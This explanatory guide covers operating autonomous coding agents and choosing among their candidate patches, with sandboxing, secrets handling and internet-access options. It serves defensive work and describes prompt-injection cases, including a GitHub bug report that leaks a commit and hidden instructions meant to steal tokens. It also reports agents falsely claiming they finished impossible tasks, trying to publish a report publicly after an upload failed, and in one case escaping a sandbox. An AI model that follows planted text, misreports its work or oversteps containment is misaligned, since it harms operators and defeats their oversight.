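# Autonomous coding agents that test and choose among their own solutions, and the oversight they need

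## How an autonomous coding agent carries out a task

An autonomous coding agent is a language model, running in a loop, that takes a written request such as "fix this bug" and works on it until it has a finished change to the code. The model only reads and produces text, so ordinary software around it, called the harness, gives it the request, runs the commands it writes and returns their output. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples. Many agents produce several complete solutions to one task, test each and return the one that looks best. They can do this for hours unsupervised, so whoever runs one has to decide beforehand what it may access or change, and then decide whether to rely on its result when it finishes.

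### The materials and an example

Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, a folder that also records every past change. A patch is a set of lines to add to and remove from those files. A test suite is a collection of small programs that each run part of the code and compare the result with the right answer. An engineer proposes adding a patch to the shared code by opening a pull request, which colleagues read and then merge or reject. Agents usually work in a container, a packaged environment with its own files and installed programs. A container is one way to build a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses the agent's commands can reach.

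In a hypothetical example, a shop sells three mugs as a bundle for $10.00. Its payment service divides the price by three and rounds, so it refunds $3.33 for each returned mug, and a customer who returns all three separately gets only $9.99. The service's 400 tests all pass because none covers returning a whole bundle one mug at a time. One evening, an engineer writes up the bug, asks a coding agent for four candidate fixes by morning, and goes home.

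### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness in OpenAI's Codex works. The harness first assembles a prompt, the full text that the model will receive. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the sandbox, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the engineer's request. Each part has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. System and developer text ranks above user text.

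A repository can add its own standing instructions in a file named AGENTS.md. The shop's file might give the command that runs the 400 tests. In *Introducing Codex* (2025), OpenAI published instructions that required the first Codex model to run every check listed in such a file, even when it had changed only the documentation.

From this prompt the model produces either a tool call or a final message. A tool call is structured text containing a command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final message.

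In a run on the refund bug, the model might first search the repository for the word "refund", and the harness returns six file names. The model then prints one of the files, which contains the faulty rounding. It writes a new test that buys the bundle, returns the three mugs and checks that the refund is $10.00. The test fails because the refund is $9.99. The model edits the code so that the last mug's refund is whatever remains of the price, $3.34, and runs the whole suite. Two old tests fail because the edit also changed refunds for mugs sold singly. The model reads the error text, narrows the edit and runs the suite again, and all 401 tests pass. It then writes a message reporting that it has fixed the bug. The loop ends solely because this message contains no tool call, and nothing in the loop checks whether the message is true.

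The engineer gets a patch and a log of the commands and their output. Most current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. A supervisor may not get to read all of it. In the data Bolin prints, Codex receives a readable summary of the reasoning and an encrypted copy of the rest, which OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

The harness is a natural place to enforce limits because the model can act only through it, but the sandbox that Codex describes to the model covers only the tool that runs shell commands. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own restrictions. If the shop had connected a tool for looking up live orders, the agent could reach real customer records through it, however strictly the container isolated the code.

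Long runs also strain the loop because every pass resends the whole history. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). After 100 steps the prompt is 200,000 tokens long, and the harness has sent about 10.1 million in total. Providers reduce the repeated work by storing the computation for the unchanged part of the prompt, so the computation needed to run the model grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run rather than its square. The prompt must still fit in the context window, the most text a model can handle in one call. OpenAI tested the first Codex model with at most 192,000 tokens, which this imaginary run would reach at step 96. When the history grows too long, today's Codex harness replaces it with a shorter substitute, and the agent continues from that. Details can be lost in the replacement, one of several problems that occur mainly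 in runs of many hours.

The engineer's four candidates come from four such loops, each in its own container with its own copy of the repository.

### The 2025 launch of Codex and its four risks

OpenAI launched Codex as a cloud service on 16 May 2025. A task took between 1 and 30 minutes. The container had a network connection while it copied the repository and installed the outside packages that the code needed, but lost it before the model took control. This was safe, but an agent that discovered a missing package halfway through could not fetch it. On 3 June OpenAI added internet access as an option. Willison's *Codex agent internet access* (2025), written the same day, reports that access was off by default and that users who turned it on could restrict it to a list of approved addresses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) says users had told the company that they understood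 the risks and wanted to decide for themselves.

A system card is a developer's report on a model's risks and the tests the developer ran. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), which covers the first Codex model, names four risks specific to the product. The second column below applies them to the shop.

| Risk | In the shop | OpenAI's mitigations | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
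| A user asks for something harmful | An employee requests malware that steals card numbers | Training to refuse, no network, monitoring of requests | Refused 97% and 98% of malware requests in two test sets |
| Prompt injection: planted text makes the agent follow an attacker | A comment in an outside package tells the agent to send away the shop's code | No network, limited files, training to ignore such text, review of the patch by the user | Ignored the planted instructions in 98% of cases |
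| Coding mistakes | The fix overpays refunds on single mugs | No network, limited files, review of the patch and log | No rate given |
| False claims of completion | The agent reports a fix that it never made | Training on impossible tasks, review of the patch and log | Admitted failure in 85% of cases, up from 15% before the training |

The last row matters most to someone who plans to leave the agent unattended. In early testing, Codex often claimed success on impossible tasks, such as modifying code that did not exist. OpenAI then trained it in environments with missing files or the wrong repository, penalising reports that did not match its actions and rewarding it for saying what was missing. The improvement was large, but on artificial examples the model still did not honestly report its failure in about one impossible task in seven.

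Using four candidates raises the chance of getting a misleading report. Suppose the shop's engineer names a file that is not in the repository, and each of four agents has a 15% chance of not admitting that it is stuck. If the four runs were independent, the chance that at least one agent would fail to admit it would be 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%. Runs of one model on one task tend to go wrong together, so the true figure is probably lower. But misleading reports would then come in groups, and an engineer who compared the four would find them in agreement.

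The 98% result for prompt injection is less reliable than it looks. The test attacks included telling the agent to abandon its task or to print "HACKED!", and a patient attacker would write more effective ones. In practice, much of the protection came from the agent's lack of network access, because an agent that followed an injected instruction still had nowhere to send the code. From 3 June, users could remove that protection by allowing network access.

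A sandbox prevents a bad command from damaging anything outside it, but it doesn't stop errors in the agent's patch. A wrong refund calculation, for example, will become part of the product unless tests or reviewers catch it. When it launched its coding agent, OpenAI said it was essential for users to review all agent-written code by hand before using it.

### What had changed by late 2026

The percentages above belong to a model from 2025. The four risks still apply, but agents now take on much longer jobs.

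METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the horizon of the company's best model was about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

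Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so these figures don't measure how long an agent works alone. Success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Asking for four candidates helps only on tasks with mixed results. If the refund bug is one that the model always gets wrong, all four patches the engineer finds in the morning will be wrong.

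Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The headline figure of a working week is therefore a poor guide to what an agent can do in a company's own messy code. METR's November update found a similar weakness in tasks that call for judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The refund bug suits an agent well by comparison, because it is easy to check whether the three refunds add up to $10.00.

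At the start of 2026, people usually left agents alone only briefly. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's data, put the median stretch of unaided work in Claude Code at about 45 seconds. The longest stretches, one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, so overnight runs were still very rare.

Agents now also work in teams, and some delegate hours of work to other agents. In one project that Anthropic describes, a group of agents worked for a total of 800 hours on an open problem in AI safety, using roughly $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment.

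Nobody has a good figure for how much of the world's code agents write, but the share is high inside the companies that build them. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, all of it subject to engineers' approval (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). The same article cites a survey in which developers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. A newer survey by the toolmaker JetBrains gives 47% and reports that 90% of developers use coding agents every week (Cross, *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, 2026). The surveys rely on what developers say, and they count different things. Still, the use of agents is clearly growing. According to Anthropic, coding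 agents are now active in more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as in late 2025.

Somebody has to read the code that agents write. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that agents made coding more productive, but that the gains did not fully reach the firms' output. Code review had become the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. An engineer who asks an agent for four patches overnight has to read all four in the morning, unless something else narrows them to one.

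### The operator's decisions

Whoever runs the agent has these things to decide, in roughly this order:

1. What the agent's commands can reach.
2. Whether it gets internet access, and to which addresses.
3. How many candidates to produce.
4. Which tests to run on each candidate.
5. Who or what chooses among them.
6. Which actions need approval during the run, and whose.
7. How to supervise the run while nobody is at the keyboard.
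8. Who reviews the chosen patch before it goes into the shared code.
9. When to stop a run that has crossed its limits, and how to investigate it.

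## Building the sandbox

A coding agent's commands can reach anything that the computer running them allows. On the shop engineer's laptop, that could include saved passwords, private files and a key to the live payment system. A sandbox limits this access to what the task needs. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a sandbox designed on the assumption that the agent is an attacker who already controls everything inside it. The sandbox has to contain the agent whether the danger comes from a planted instruction or the agent's own mistake.

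### Four levels of isolation

The kernel is the core of an operating system. A program opens a file, starts another program or uses the network by sending the kernel a request, known as a system call. A sandbox runs on a host computer, and sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the agent's commands can reach.

The lightest kind of sandbox restricts an ordinary process, or running program. On macOS, the built-in tool Seatbelt enforces rules about files and network use. On Linux, bubblewrap gives a process a limited view of the computer's files, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls. Codex uses these tools on users' own computers, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

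A container has its own files, process list and network settings, but its programs still send their system calls to the host's kernel. A single kernel bug therefore exposes every container on the machine (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). gVisor adds a layer between the container and the host's kernel that intercepts the system calls and handles them itself. A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs a separate, stripped-down kernel on simulated hardware. An agent that took over this kernel would still have to break through the program that manages the virtual machine.

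| Isolation | Shares with the host | What it stops | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process (Seatbelt, bubblewrap, seccomp) | Kernel, installed programs and any files the rules leave open | Whatever the rules forbid | Little delay, but someone must get the rules right |
| Container | Kernel | Access to the host's files and processes | Large images to store and start |
| Container with its own kernel layer (gVisor) | Host kernel, behind the extra layer | Most direct contact with the host's kernel | Slower, and some build tools misbehave |
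| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Hardware and the program that manages the virtual machine | Direct contact with the host's kernel | Boot time, reserved memory, harder to watch from outside |

Sandbox startup times vary widely. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a tool for restricting processes, with a target startup time of under 10 milliseconds. Firecracker boots in a few hundred milliseconds. A full virtual machine often takes tens of seconds, according to *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025). These differences matter for a tool that builds a new sandbox for every command, but hardly at all for a job that runs overnight.

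Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but does not rank Seatbelt, because its ranking depends on which attacks the operator expects. He lists the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build among those without a separate kernel, so an engineer who accepts the defaults on a laptop gets one of the lighter sandboxes.

*How we contain Claude across products* describes how Anthropic uses three of the four levels. In the chat product, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code restricts processes on the user's machine. Cowork, a product for office workers who may not be able to judge a shell command, uses a virtual machine. The standard components have been dependable, and the part that failed was a network filter Anthropic wrote itself. That is a good reason for a small company to use a maintained product instead of building its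 own. Anthropic also overlooked that customers' security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

### How capable the contained models are

On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. The target, Zero Energy, was a simulated company network that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing. It had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra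 succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public versions might refuse to hack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. The lack of defenders makes the test less like an attack on a well-run company and more like an unattended overnight run.

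The result shows that a current model can find weaknesses its hosts never noticed, given about as many hours as the shop's engineer is away. It doesn't measure how well any sandbox contains an agent, because breaking into a network is a different task from escaping a microVM. Still, a sandbox is no longer adequate if its security depends on the agent overlooking a forgotten password or an open service. For unattended work with a model this capable, a microVM is worth the modest extra overhead.

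### Files and settings

The operator next decides which files the agent can read and which it can change. Default settings often allow broad read access. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write only inside the project folder but read almost the whole computer, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. The guide shows how to block access to the home folder except for the project inside it. Without that change, a command could read the engineer's login keys.

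Some files inside the project also need protection. Codex makes three folders read-only even where the agent may otherwise write: `.git`, which holds the version history, and `.codex` and `.agents`, which hold settings and instructions for agents. An agent that could rewrite the history could destroy the record a reviewer needs to undo its changes. Git can also run scripts stored in `.git`, with the engineer's own access. An agent that could change its settings might loosen the limits on its next run. Standing instructions such as AGENTS.md carry a similar risk, because the harness loads them every time, including any text an attacker has added.

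*Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a sandbox that receives the original repository as a read-only folder. The agent makes its own copy and works there. It can rewrite the copy's history but cannot write to the original. The operator takes out only the finished patch.

### Secrets and the two phases of a Codex run

An agent should have only the secrets (passwords, keys and tokens) that it needs. In a February 2026 experiment at Anthropic, a researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included an instruction to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude followed it in 24 of 25 repeats. Claude's training to resist planted text was little help because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped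 the theft.

Codex's cloud service deals with this by making secrets available only during the setup phase, as it does by default with the network connection. The operator's setup script can use any secrets the operator has supplied, and OpenAI removes them before the model takes control. The shop's script could use a token to download the company's private packages, and the agent could then use those packages without having access to the token.

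Two mistakes can leave a key or token within the agent's reach. The first is entering it as an ordinary environment variable, a named value that programs can read, instead of as a secret. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* distinguishes the two, and ordinary variables remain available for the whole task. The second is letting a setup script write a token into a file, as some package managers do when they log in. Removing the secret from the environment would not necessarily delete that file.

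When the agent needs an outside service, OpenAI advises keeping the service's key outside the sandbox and routing requests through a broker, a program that adds the key to them. In *Tracekit Box*, the virtual machine contains only a meaningless placeholder. A program on the host replaces it with the real key in requests to approved addresses, and blanks out the key if it appears in a reply. This prevents theft of the key but not misuse of the service. An agent that could send refund requests through a broker could still refund real customers by mistake.

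### Memory and other limits

A sandbox also needs limits on memory, processor time, disk space and total duration, so that one runaway command can't disable the machine. The memory limit is the hardest to set. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured Claude Code's memory use on 144 software tasks with two models. The agent software itself needed about 185 MB. Running tests or installing packages raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, in bursts that lasted only a second or two. In the most extreme case, a task that averaged 264 MB peaked at 4,060 MB.

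A memory limit near the average would therefore kill the agent's tests, while a limit near the peak would leave most of the memory idle. That idle memory is a serious expense for a cloud provider with thousands of agents, but it costs little for four agents, which need 16 GB in total at 4 GB each. Some headroom is also sensible, because agents tend to run the same tests repeatedly, and a limit that is high enough for the first run may be too low for a later one. At least 85% of the tasks included three or more identical test commands in a row, and in the worst case 502 MB of memory built up without being released.

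If the harness runs inside the sandbox, an out-of-memory crash can end the whole run and lose the model's accumulated work. Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop outside the virtual machine so that the agent can still respond and help find the fault when the machine fails.

### Identical copies, snapshots and disposal

The four agents working on the refund bug each need a separate environment. If they shared a test database, their results could depend on which agent ran its test first. For example, the first agent's test might return three mugs and mark the order as refunded. The second agent's test would then fail when it tried to return the same mugs, even if that agent's patch was correct.

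The environments also have to start identical. Zheng and colleagues gave an agent the same task three times, and it took 222, 259 and 402 seconds and produced three entirely different solutions. That variety makes several candidates useful. But if one environment has a newer version of the payment library, differences in the results may come from the library rather than the patches.

Codex's cloud service saves the state of a container after setup and reuses it for up to 12 hours. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a similar scheme that uses a setup script and saved environments. This is mainly meant to save time, but runs that start from the same saved state also get the same packages. A candidate that starts after the saved state has expired could get newer versions, unless the setup script names exact ones. Docker, which makes container software, lets users specify a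 sandbox's workspace, tools, resources and credentials in a single file, so that colleagues can build the same sandbox.

A snapshot is a saved state from which an environment can start again. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports that a snapshot of the files alone takes 10 to 100 milliseconds, while a Firecracker snapshot, which includes the memory of running programs, takes 0.2 to 2 seconds to save and 0.12 to 0.7 seconds to restore. Files and memory must be restored to the same moment. Otherwise, a database program might still have a refund in memory that no longer exists in its files.

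One snapshot can start several branches. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes doing this with containers and checking that the restored copies behaved like the original, but such checks can't prove that the copies are identical. The shop can avoid most of the difficulty by stopping the database before taking the snapshot. Each copy then starts its own database from the same files.

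When a run ends, the operator copies out the patch and the log and deletes the rest, including half-finished installations and anything harmful the agent left behind. Thoughtworks' *Sandboxed execution for coding agents* (2026) describes a trade-off between disposable and lasting environments, since a lasting one lets an interrupted session resume. For an overnight job, occasional snapshots of a disposable machine provide most of that benefit. If the agent has done something suspicious, the operator should keep the run's snapshot for the investigation.

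### When the sandbox differs from the real system

Tests show how a patch behaves in the sandbox, which may differ from how it behaves for customers. Suppose the shop's real database rounds every amount to whole cents, while the sandbox uses a lighter database that keeps fractions. One candidate removes the rounding from the code, so each mug refunds $3.3333. In the sandbox, the three refunds add up to $9.9999, which the test rounds to $10.00, and the patch passes. In the real system, the database stores each refund as $3.33, so the customer still gets $9.99. All four candidates could pass this way, so producing more wouldn't expose the problem.

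Differences can also make good code fail its tests. If a test needs a currency service that the sandbox can't contact, it will fail whatever the agent does. A test can also fail because the sandbox runs out of memory. In either case, the agent may spend hours repairing code that works, or change the test. The simplest precaution is to run all 400 tests in the new sandbox before any agent starts. Any failure is then a fault in the sandbox, since the same tests pass in the shop's normal environment. This check won't catch false passes like the one above. The shop can prevent those only by giving the sandbox the same database and settings as the real service.

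### How sandboxes fail in practice

Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents, and fewer than 40% of these users ran them in a sandbox. He recruited respondents through his own contacts and his university, so the figure is only a rough indication. Respondents' complaints included difficult setup and awkward file sharing.

Sandboxes block some ordinary work. Docker's own commands, for example, don't run inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic suggests listing them as exceptions that run outside it, though each exception weakens the protection. Codex has a switch that turns off both the sandbox and the approval requests, which OpenAI advises against unless a container provides the isolation instead. Claude Code can also lose its sandbox by accident. If a required program is missing, it shows a warning, which nobody will see during an unattended run, and then runs the commands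 unprotected unless the operator has changed the `failIfUnavailable` setting.

A well-chosen sandbox can make work easier, though. Anthropic found that its sandbox cut permission requests in Claude Code by 84%, because commands inside the boundary no longer needed individual approval. People are more likely to leave a sandbox on if it already contains the tools they need.

Sharing a service also weakens the isolation between sandboxes. If four microVMs use one writable package store, a package that one agent damages will reach the other three. On Codex's business plans, everyone with access to an environment shares its saved state, so a bad package installed during setup could reach colleagues' runs. A service that controls the host is a worse risk. Anthropic warns that giving a sandbox access to Docker's control channel effectively gives it access to the host.

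The agent's files can also cause harm after they leave the sandbox. If the shop's engineer copies the chosen patch to a laptop and runs the tests there, the agent's code runs with the engineer's access and no sandbox. Code editors and build servers may also run project files automatically. The engineer should test the patch in a fresh sandbox and check it for changes to scripts and settings before opening it anywhere else.

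*Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that researchers found flaws in widely used sandbox products. Prasakis mentions a more serious case, in which an OpenAI agent system escaped its sandbox and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Operators should install security updates promptly and shouldn't put anything in a sandbox that they can't risk losing.

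### A configuration for the refund bug

The shop could set up its overnight job like this:

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Isolation | Four microVMs, one for each candidate, with the harness outside |
| Readable files | A copy of the repository and the installed packages, but nothing from the engineer's laptop |
| Writable files | The agent's copy of the code and a temporary folder |
| Protected files | The original repository, AGENTS.md and the agent's settings |
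| Secrets | A package token during setup only, and no payment key at any time |
| Data | Invented customers and orders, in the same database version that the real service uses |
| Payments | A stand-in payment service inside each microVM, with the real one's rounding rules |
| Network | On during setup, off while the agent works |
| Limits for each microVM | 4 GB of memory, 2 processor cores, 20 GB of disk and 10 hours |
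| Starting point | One snapshot, taken after setup and after all 400 tests have passed |
| At the end | Copy out the patch and the log, then delete the microVM |

Before going home, the engineer should test the sandbox by trying, from inside one of the microVMs, to open a file on the laptop, change AGENTS.md, contact an outside website and find the package token. All four attempts should fail. The check takes a few minutes and can reveal a mistyped path or a sandbox that never started. Codex has a command for testing its local sandbox this way.

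## Deciding how much internet access to grant

A coding agent uses the internet mainly to install packages, read documentation and call outside services while it tests its code. The refund job needs only packages, which the setup script installs beforehand. An agent adding a new delivery company to the checkout would also need to read that company's current manual, and perhaps send requests to its test server. An operator who works out what a task needs can usually keep most of the internet blocked.

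OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists the risks as prompt injection, exfiltration of code or secrets, malicious or vulnerable software, and code with licence restrictions. An agent with web access may also find a published answer and copy it instead of solving the task.

### Prompt injection and exfiltration

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, in which they put instructions in a web page, a bug report or a package's manual. An agent that reads these instructions may carry them out.

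In OpenAI's example, a user gives Codex a link to a bug report on the code-hosting site GitHub and asks for a fix. The report describes an error, includes a command that supposedly reproduces it, and asks for the output. The command sends the latest commit (a recorded change to the code, with a message describing it) to an outside server. Codex fetches the report and runs the command, and the attacker receives the commit message. The command would normally send the changed lines of code too. Training a model to notice suspicious text is only a partial defence, because engineers routinely run commands from bug reports.

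The leak needs private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Security researchers call this combination the "lethal trifecta", and removing any one of the three prevents the theft:

- Without private data, the attacker has nothing to steal, although a hijacked agent could still attack other computers.
- Without untrusted text, no attacker is directing the agent, although it could still leak something by mistake.
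- Without a way out, the agent can't send the data anywhere, although planted text could still make it write a harmful patch.

For the refund job, the internet connection is the easiest of the three to remove, because the agent needs the shop's private code and nobody at the shop has read every line of the packages it uses.

Agents can leak information by mistake. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, failed, and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic reviewer, a separate model that approves or blocks the agent's actions, stopped the attempt to publish.

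In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests and comments for attacks hidden in text that GitHub's pages don't display but most agents receive. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. The most common aim was to steal the agent's secrets. One attack on Google's Gemini coding tool looked to people like an ordinary bug report, but its hidden text contained instructions for the project's agent to copy an access token to a place where a later step might reveal it.

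The attackers chose their targets with some care. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were aimed at projects of six large technology companies, and nine named the target agent's own tools or output fields. In November 2026, 34 were still online and intact, some in issues the maintainers had closed. The search excluded visible instructions, so the true number of attacks is higher. A small company is unlikely to encounter such an attack by chance, but if its agent reads bug reports from the public, anyone can send it a malicious one.

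### Malicious, invented and outdated packages

Package managers download code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Many packages run some code during installation, and the rest runs when a test uses it. A malicious package therefore gets the same access as the agent's own commands, and the attacker doesn't need to manipulate the model.

Agents can be tricked into installing such packages. *CARI* (2026) tested attacks on Codex and Claude Code running older and smaller models. About 60% succeeded overall, but attacks that led the agent to install an untrusted package succeeded at least 93% of the time. Attempts to change file permissions or add a fake login key never worked. The agents may have been reacting to the wording, since those attempts used obviously sensitive commands, while a request to install a package looks like routine work.

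Models also invent package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. An attacker can register an invented name, upload malware under it and wait for someone to install it, which is called slopsquatting. 104 of the invented names came from all five models, so one registration could catch users of several companies' models.

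Such registrations are still rare. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. If 4% of the packages a model names are invented and 1% of the invented names get registered, about one mention in 2,500 leads to a newly registered package, which may be harmless. That estimate treats all the names alike, but an attacker would choose the ones that models repeat most often. Churilov tested models that could not look anything up. An agent that checks the registry will notice when a package doesn't exist, but the check will pass once an attacker has registered the name.

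Real packages can be risky as well, because old versions often have known security flaws. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) examined package changes in popular GitHub projects. Agents chose a version with a known flaw 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A safe version was already available in 87% of the agents' cases. The agents and people may have been doing different work, so the higher rate doesn't prove that agents choose worse.

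Cutting off the network can make agents more likely to choose outdated packages, because the model then has to rely on its memory. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 programming tasks that called for outside packages. The model chose an outdated version in 42 of 146 runs (29%). It never did so in Python or JavaScript, mostly because it used commands that fetch the latest release. GitHub Actions, a system for automated jobs, has no such command, and the model chose an outdated version in all 30 runs there.

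YUL, the tool that Sharma and colleagues built, checks each package against the registry before the agent can add it to the project. It rejects nonexistent packages and outdated versions, and gives the agent the version to use. With YUL, 39 of the 42 runs in which Opus first chose an outdated version ended on the latest one. But the newest version isn't always the safest, because an attacker who takes over a popular package spreads malware through a new release. Some teams therefore wait several days before updating.

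The refund fix needs no new packages, so a reviewer should be suspicious of any patch that adds one.

### Copied code and looked-up answers

Code on a public website usually comes with a licence. Some licences forbid commercial use, and others require anyone who distributes a program containing the code to publish the program's source. If an agent pasted a rounding routine from a web page into the payment service, the shop could be violating a licence that nobody there had read. Tests can't detect this, and a reviewer might notice only by checking the log for the pages the agent visited. Models can also reproduce code from their training data, so disconnecting the agent from the internet reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

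Copying an answer can be harmless or useful. If the refund bug were in a public payment library whose maintainers had already fixed it, the shop would probably be glad to have their fix, provided the licence allowed it. Copying becomes a problem when a company is testing agents on old bugs, because an agent that finds the published fix hasn't shown that it can solve the bug itself. Copying also makes it less useful to have several candidates, since four agents that copy the same page will produce the same answer, including any mistakes.

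### Options from strictest to loosest

| Option | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Sending data out, reading web pages, downloading packages | Planted text already in the repository, package versions chosen from memory, and tasks the agent can't finish |
| Packages installed beforehand, then off | The same, while the agent works | A malicious package can act during setup, when the network is on |
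| Cached search | Contact with live web pages | Planted text that was on a page when the search company saved it, and outdated information |
| Allowlist | Connections to unlisted addresses | Anything an attacker can post or receive on a listed site |
| Read-only request methods | Ordinary uploads | Harmful downloads, and data hidden in the address of a request |
| Filtering proxy | Whatever its rules recognise | Disguised data, misuse of approved services and mistakes in the rules |
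| Unrestricted | Nothing | Every risk above, with only the model and any reviewer as a defence |

Operators can combine several of these. Read-only methods and a filtering proxy, for example, work best on top of a short allowlist.

Turning the network off doesn't always close every connection. In Claude Code's cloud service, the network setting doesn't block traffic to GitHub, to tools the user has connected, or to services whose keys the operator has stored, because Anthropic routes that traffic separately. GitHub says the firewall around its Copilot agent doesn't cover setup steps or certain connected tools. An operator who wants an agent offline should therefore disconnect its tools too.

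**Installing packages beforehand** suits most repairs to existing code. But during setup, the network is on and the secrets are still available, so a malicious package could steal the shop's package token before the agent starts. Installing the exact versions that the shop already runs makes this much less likely.

**Cached search.** Codex normally searches a stored index of the web that OpenAI maintains, instead of opening live pages. The agent never contacts the website, so it can't leak a secret to the site's owner through the web address it requests. The saved text could still contain an attacker's instructions, and OpenAI advises users to treat it as untrusted. Codex switches to live search by default if the user gives it full access to the computer.

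An **allowlist** is a list of the only addresses the sandbox may contact. It is a weak boundary when anyone can post material on a listed site. Codex's ready-made list for package downloads has 71 domains, including github.com. Docker's *Policies* warns that allowing github.com means allowing everything its users have posted there. The agent could read an attacker's instructions from one GitHub page and post the shop's code to another.

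The default list in Claude Code's cloud service is broader. It includes GitHub's page for sharing snippets of text and every address ending in amazonaws.com, where Amazon's customers rent storage. An attacker can rent storage there too, and the allowlist will let the agent reach it just as it lets the agent reach the shop's own. Anthropic also warns operators to check what the agent's login credentials let it do on an allowed site.

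More specific rules help. GitHub lets an operator approve a single folder on a website instead of the whole site. The shop could also copy the packages it needs to its own server and allow only that address.

**Read-only methods.** Every web request has a method, such as GET to fetch a page or POST to submit data. Codex can restrict an agent to GET and two other methods meant for reading. This would have blocked the leak in OpenAI's example, which used POST. It would also prevent an agent from publishing stolen code as a package on an allowed registry such as PyPI. An attacker could get around the restriction by telling the agent to put the data in the address of a GET request, but would then need to see the requests the site receives, which is much harder on PyPI's servers than on the attacker's own. The restriction is therefore far more effective with a short allowlist than with open access.

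A filtering proxy is a program outside the sandbox that all of the agent's traffic must pass through. The simplest version checks only the name of the requested site. Claude Code's built-in proxy works this way and doesn't decrypt traffic, so Anthropic warns that a program could name an allowed site and then reach a different one. A stricter proxy decrypts each request and checks its full address and contents. It takes more work to set up, because the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate, and it can still miss data that an attacker has disguised.

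Codex's proxy for local use is off by default. If a user turns on network access but not the proxy, the agent's commands have unrestricted internet access. With the proxy on, Codex blocks every outside address until the user allows some, and a rule that denies a site overrides one that allows it.

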